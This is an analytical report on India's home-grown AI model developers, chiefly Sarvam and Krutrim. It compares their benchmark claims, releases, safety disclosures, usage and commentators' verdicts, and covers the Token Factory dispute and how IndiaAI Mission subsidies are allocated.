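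Sarvam-30B did much worse in Soket's tests. Soket ran eight models of similar size on two Indian-language tests, and Sarvam-30B came seventh on MILU, which tests knowledge, and last on XQuAD-IN, which tests reading comprehension. Soket is a competitor, but it does not seem to have run the model badly, since its scores for Sarvam-30B on MATH-500 and MBPP, which test mathematics and coding, are within 0.1 points of Sarvam's own. The results more likely differ because Sarvam's test rewards fluent chat, while Soket's tests reward correct answers.

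Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. According to a Taiwanese report, *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), the average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the Indian-language score from 30.1 to 79.1. If the February model really scored only 30.1, its 90% win rate in the earlier test was weak evidence of how well it would do in practice. The scores come from Sarvam's internal tests, not from independent audits in banks, call centres or government offices, according to the model card (the document published with a model).

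Sarvam now claims that its upgraded 105B model performs similarly to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google's cheapest line, at less than a fifth of the price (Faisal, 2026, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model, Claims Gemini Flash-Lite Performance*). Even by Sarvam's account, its best model competes on price rather than with the strongest systems.

Independent results are scarce. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers, classes most of the tests in Sarvam's tables as "legacy" evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, including MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. Indic LLM-Arena, where users vote on answers in Indian languages, would be a better check on the claims about language, but published rankings of these models are hard to find. The full headline of Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) also calls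 Indian AI the weakest. The article counted only two Indian models among 257 on sale worldwide.

### The November 2026 releases

The IndiaAI Mission released two models on 3 November 2026: Soket's EKA-1 and ZenteiQ's Dhīr. *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) counts three because Dhīr comes in two sizes. EKA-1 is for mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks, and covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages. Dhīr covers ten Indian languages and English, and is small enough to run offline on a phone, according to *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (IANS, 2026).

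EKA-1's best-supported advantage is speed. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, makes long answers slow and expensive, and only six of EKA-1's 52 layers use it. In Soket's tests with 100 simultaneous requests, EKA-1 produced long outputs at about three times the rate of Sarvam-30B. For the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, its tokenizer also needs 5% fewer tokens than Sarvam-105B's and 69% fewer than that of Qwen3, a Chinese model. Customers usually pay by the token, so this directly affects their costs.

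Soket's claim to the highest score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, is less reliable. Soket measured 95.1 for EKA-1 and 41.5 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7-Flash, but Sarvam had measured 96.3 for GLM-4.7-Flash on the same test. Soket also measured 88.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash on MBPP, a similar test, so its HumanEval set-up probably parsed some rivals' answers incorrectly.

A third release followed on 26 November, when the ministry launched Chariot-1, a language model with a companion text-to-speech model. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes its developer, Chariot, as one of the first four teams selected, but the original four included Gan.ai and not Chariot. Chariot's founders include Suvrat Bhooshan (Faisal, *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, 2026), who also founded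 Gan.ai. Chariot has probably taken over Gan.ai's place in the programme, although neither the company nor the government has said so.

### Safety testing

Most of these developers say little about safety, and none of the main releases came with detailed safety results. Kallappa and colleagues trained Krutrim-1 on about 20,000 safety examples but report no test of whether this worked. They offer a few sample conversations as evidence that the model does not favour any religion or caste. The Krutrim-2 page mentions no safety tests.

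Sarvam describes more safety work. It assembled examples of general and specifically Indian risks, used automated attacks to find prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and trained the model on safe answers to them. Its benchmark tables include no safety test, so outsiders can't tell how often the finished models still fail. Soket says it will add safety results once it finishes reinforcement learning, but it has already published the weights, as Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) reported on 3 December. The launch reports on Dhīr and Chariot-1 describe no safety tests.

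*BharatBBQ* (2025), an outside study, measured how much models, including two of Sarvam's older ones, rely on stereotypes when answering questions about Indian society in eight languages. Higher scores mean more stereotyping. Sarvam-M scored between 0.16 and 0.27, and Sarvam-1 between 0.29 and 0.46. Sarvam-1 was not trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

### How much people use them

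Download figures are too patchy for a proper comparison. One estimate, with no clear date or source, puts Krutrim's models at roughly 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. AIKosh, the government's much smaller model repository, shows an undated running total of 307 downloads for Sarvam-1.

Download counts would leave out most of Sarvam's users, who use its models through its own products. The 30B model powers Samvaad, its service for automated phone and chat conversations, and the 105B model powers its assistant, Indus. Sarvam has not said how many people use either product. Business Today found that American and Chinese models handle almost all AI work in India, and Sarvam itself now sells access to Chinese models.

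### Plans and deliveries

Sarvam first agreed to build a 70-billion-parameter model but delivered a 105-billion-parameter one, later than planned. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* gave the end of 2025 as the expected date for the 70B model. Sarvam launched its two models on 18 February 2026, and AIKosh (2026) posted the 105B weights on 6 March. The larger size partly reflects the model's design, which uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token as a conventional 70B model would.

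Sarvam may still release a 70B model. *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026), a news agency report from July, says a new Sarvam platform will offer models of 7 and 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. No other report confirms this, and it would be odd for Sarvam to train a 70B model on a sixth of the data it used for its 105B model.

The other three companies in the first group have delivered much less than they promised:

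- Soket's EKA-1 has 26.3 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, and took about 18 months instead of 12.
- Gnani has released a 5-billion-parameter research preview of its promised 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Voice&Data's *Gnani.ai unveils Inya VoiceOS under India AI Mission* says that the larger model is still planned.
- If Chariot-1 replaces the model Gan.ai promised, its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

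Smaller models are not necessarily worse, but the companies won their places with the larger figures.

Sarvam plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and price it at a fifth of what foreign rivals charge, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. It announced the plan on 30 July 2026. A machine-written Chinese summary, 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), says Sarvam expected to finish within six months, which would mean by the end of January 2027. That is ambitious, given that Sarvam's largest model so far is about a tenth of the size.

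Krutrim was also preparing another model in 2025, but Entrepreneur India reported that year that layoffs had put the launch in doubt. Krutrim does not appear to have released it before turning to cloud services, so Krutrim-2 remains its most capable published language model.

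## How have commentators ranked their progress?

Krutrim was India's most prominent AI startup in 2024, but by early 2026 commentators were treating Sarvam as the leader. Few publish a formal ranking. Most profile one company or mention two or three in passing, and they variously judge companies on valuation, models released, revenue, users, or independence from foreign technology. Sarvam looks strong on models and independence but much weaker on revenue and users.

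### How Sarvam overtook Krutrim

Krutrim's early reputation owed a lot to its $1 billion valuation and Aggarwal's promises. In May 2026, Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* described the company as having been "front and centre" in Indian AI until the second half of 2025.

Outlook Business' *From Krutrim to Sarvam*, written soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, listed eight Indian developers without ranking them. Sarvam appeared first and Krutrim sixth, but the magazine chose Krutrim to compare with DeepSeek, so it probably still saw Krutrim as India's main contender. The comparison is unreliable. It listed a model called Krutrim Pro as having 150 billion parameters, though the largest model Krutrim has released has 12 billion, and it described DeepSeek, which develops language models, as a specialist in surveillance and facial recognition.

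A year later, commentators had almost stopped discussing Krutrim. *The Sarvam Moment*, Business Today's cover story from March 2026, does not mention the company. It wrongly calls Sarvam's 30B and 105B India's first home-grown foundation models, since Krutrim had trained Krutrim-1 from scratch two years earlier.

Inc42 wrote that Sarvam "picked up the baton" after its first major funding round, but the dates don't fit that explanation well. Sarvam raised $41 million in December 2023, a month before Krutrim became a unicorn, and its next large round came after Inc42's article. The government's choice of Sarvam in April 2025 and Sarvam's February 2026 models more likely explain the change. Sarvam presented those models at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where it took part in several sessions. Krutrim appeared in none, according to a TechCrunch report that AIChief reposted.

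### Verdicts on Krutrim

Outlook Business blamed Krutrim's troubles mainly on management. Aggarwal's speed had worked in ride-hailing, where Ola once matched a new Uber service within 24 hours. A senior Krutrim executive argued that AI is different, because a company competes with Google and OpenAI from the first day and needs either a niche or years of steady work on one product. Employees described teams of 30 engineers in which perhaps 15 were active. Access to an API could take nearly a month instead of a few minutes, because the people who knew where to find it had left.

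These accounts are anonymous, but Inc42's staff figures support them. Its sources said that Krutrim shrank from more than 550 employees in August 2025 to 150 or 160 in March 2026. Many of the roughly 400 people who left probably did so by choice, since the press counted only about half that many layoffs.

Others were more sympathetic. Shayak Mazumdar, founder of the AI startup Adya, told Outlook Business that Indian companies in general face pressure to make money quickly. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, thought Krutrim could still become viable if Aggarwal, who was also trying to turn around Ola Electric, gave experienced managers real authority. The magazine itself advised picking a niche and delegating.

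Krutrim at least narrowed its aims by turning to cloud services. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told TechCrunch that the move made commercial sense. He was more cautious about Krutrim's reported profit, saying, "The standard of proof must rise with the claim." Krutrim has not met that standard, since it has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from other Ola companies.

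Inc42 also called the shift pragmatic but was less hopeful. Krutrim already had a cloud business, so the announcement mostly meant shelving everything else. A founder who had used the service said that Krutrim had been too ambitious before its product had enough depth, and that customers had little reason beyond cost to choose it over Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Gogia asked whether Krutrim can make money, and it may still be able to. Inc42 mostly judged the company on its promises, which it clearly hasn't kept.

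### Verdicts on Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Soket

The best case for Sarvam is its independence. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Business Today that the company measures progress by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive model it has in-house, not by revenue or valuation. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of AI & Beyond, similarly argued that India's ability to build its own models matters more than their size.

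Bindra also came close to ranking the developers. He named Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen as India's three key efforts and called Sarvam the most comprehensive, citing its assistant, its models for phones and other devices, and its speech and vision tools. He was judging breadth rather than quality, and he advised against comparing Indian models with the global leaders on size or completeness. He still said that Indians "sometimes take too much pride in frugality" and worried that Sarvam's cluster of about 4,000 GPUs was modest by world standards.

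Inc42 credited both Gnani and Sarvam with showing that Indian startups can build such models. Gnani may lead Sarvam in usage. Business Today reported that Gnani handles tens of millions of voice interactions a day for more than 200 businesses, while Sarvam claimed just over two million conversations a day in July. These figures may not be comparable, because one conversation can contain many interactions.

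Fewer commentators have assessed BharatGen individually. Business Today presented it mainly as a collaboration between academic institutions. Soket is even harder to rank because EKA-1 came out only in November 2026, after most of these assessments.

The doubts about Sarvam concern its revenue and its foreign rivals. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, Google's Gemini had 229 million and Anthropic's Claude had 72.3 million. Indians spent about ₹112.8 crore on the ChatGPT app between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for all of FY26.

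The comparison is a little unfair, because Sarvam sells mostly to businesses and public bodies. Its technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, India's identity system. SBI Life, an insurer, is introducing Sarvam's Samvaad service for 80 million customers, although that number measures potential reach rather than use.

The business market is also small so far. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Sarvam investor Lightspeed, told Business Today that Indian companies spend at best a few hundred million dollars on AI. Sarvam's valuation is several times that. Mohapatra expects the market to grow to tens of billions and thinks rules on local hosting will help Sarvam with banks and government. But he said large companies test suppliers against each other, so Sarvam can't count on being Indian to win their business.

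Sarvam now seems to be focusing more on sales. In November it appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, who had run Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) said the bigger test would be building a sustainable global business.

### The Token Factory dispute

Sarvam opened its inference service, Token Factory, on 16 November 2026. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, counted eight models on the service. Six were Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, one was Sarvam's own, and one was Google's Gemma.

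Awkwardly for Sarvam, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported a day after the launch that its other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned against dependence on foreign models. According to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), Raghavan said that India, which exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth under colonial rule, now exports data and imports intelligence. By 19 November there was an online backlash, which Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) attributed to Sarvam's role as a leading advocate of Indian AI independence.

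The most serious charge was about public money. Bordoloi, who mostly defended Sarvam, conceded that the state was in a way subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. Kumar denied this on X, saying that Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train its 105B model and that "we serve multiple open-weight models on GPUs we have privately procured". webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), which carried his reply, put the subsidy at 40% of computing costs, which counts against earlier reports that it had risen to 100%.

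The ministry defended Sarvam on 25 November. Its most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the ministry saw no misuse and the government was still supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model. He argued that AI companies need revenue, and said several other startups had approached the ministry with similar services. He said government departments also use open-weight models because this keeps their data in India.

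Krishnan said he based his conclusion partly on "what Sarvam has told us". Neither Sarvam nor the ministry has published contracts, usage records or an audit showing which GPUs run Token Factory. Kumar's account is plausible, because Sarvam raised $309 million in 2026 and, according to Dhruvaraj, has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Its first allocation of subsidised GPUs covered only about six months of continuous use and has probably run out. But Sarvam may have newer subsidised GPUs for the trillion-parameter model, and only usage records could show that none of them serve Token Factory's customers.

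There is no good evidence that subsidised GPUs are running Chinese models. It is harder to dismiss the weaker charge that government help with training costs left Sarvam with more of its own money to spend on Token Factory. The effect is probably small, because the planned support is less than a tenth of what Sarvam raised this year.

Critics also worried about data security. A Chinese model can run in India without sending customers' data to China, but the company running it can still lose that data. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan reported that underground markets sell prompts and responses from inference providers for around $1,000 a terabyte, and that some of this material exposes login tokens and the internal networks of banks. They said India has no mature security standard for these providers. That problem would affect Krutrim's customers as much as Sarvam's.

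Bordoloi defended Token Factory on the grounds that Chinese open-weight models are cheap, capable and legal to redistribute, so Sarvam can fund its research by selling access to them. But he also thought the race to build frontier models was too crowded and expensive for a new entrant, and that India should look to its earlier success in software services. If he is right, the trillion-parameter model may not make sense, even though Token Factory does.

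### Is Sarvam following Krutrim?

Token Factory narrows the difference between the two companies, since both now sell computing services. But Sarvam is still building models, and released its upgraded 105B model six days after opening Token Factory.

Which models customers use will matter more than which ones Token Factory offers. Inc42 mainly objected that Krutrim's shift took the company away from the part of AI where most of the value is created. The same would be true of Sarvam if nearly all of Token Factory's customers chose Chinese models, but Sarvam has not published usage by model. A successful trillion-parameter model would be the clearest sign that the service is funding research rather than replacing it.

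### Is the state backing too few companies?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan thought the dispute over Sarvam distracted from a larger failure. In their view, India has picked a few champions without creating the conditions for an industry, which would also need companies working on chips, data, security and applications. They cited the news site ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to 8 October 2026. Developers of foundation models received 16 of the approvals and about 83% of the money, while researchers and students received 0.8%.

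Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), published in February, found that more than 85% of the computing subsidy had already gone to developers of generative models. Some concentration is inevitable, because training a large model costs far more than a typical research project. One of the critics' examples, a subsidy of only ₹18 for some researchers, may be less damning than it sounds, because at the usual 40% rate the whole bill would have been ₹45, enough for less than half an hour on one H100 at the lowest price in the government's bidding. But ThePrint's figures leave less than 4% for everyone outside model building, research and the public sector, which is very little for the rest of an industry.

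The mission has also spent more slowly than planned. According to Takshashila, it spent ₹19 crore in its first full financial year, with a revised estimate of ₹800 crore for the second (cut from ₹2,000 crore) and a budget of ₹1,000 crore for the third. These amounts total about 18% of the five-year budget. If the government spends what it originally approved, it could therefore support more companies without taking money from Sarvam or BharatGen.

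Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objected to the emphasis on computing power. He argued that GPUs become cheaper without public help, so subsidising them mostly speeds up development by a few years, while India neglects the data in its many languages that could give it an advantage. That time could matter a great deal to a company competing now, but his argument is stronger for the mission as a whole, which is meant to outlast any one model.

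The government answers that its support is already broad. In June 2026, The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* quoted Krishnan at the launch of a video model by Avataar, one of the smaller recipients, saying that the mission supports many kinds of model. Ministers later told Parliament about 237 projects with subsidised computing and 58 approved centres of excellence, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* also reports 62 prototypes and 20 deployed systems. These are counts of projects, so they don't contradict the critics, who are counting money.

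The government may also try to create demand. A week before Token Factory opened, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. That would help developers who have models but few customers. It could also protect the existing champions from competition, unless smaller developers get a fair chance at the contracts.
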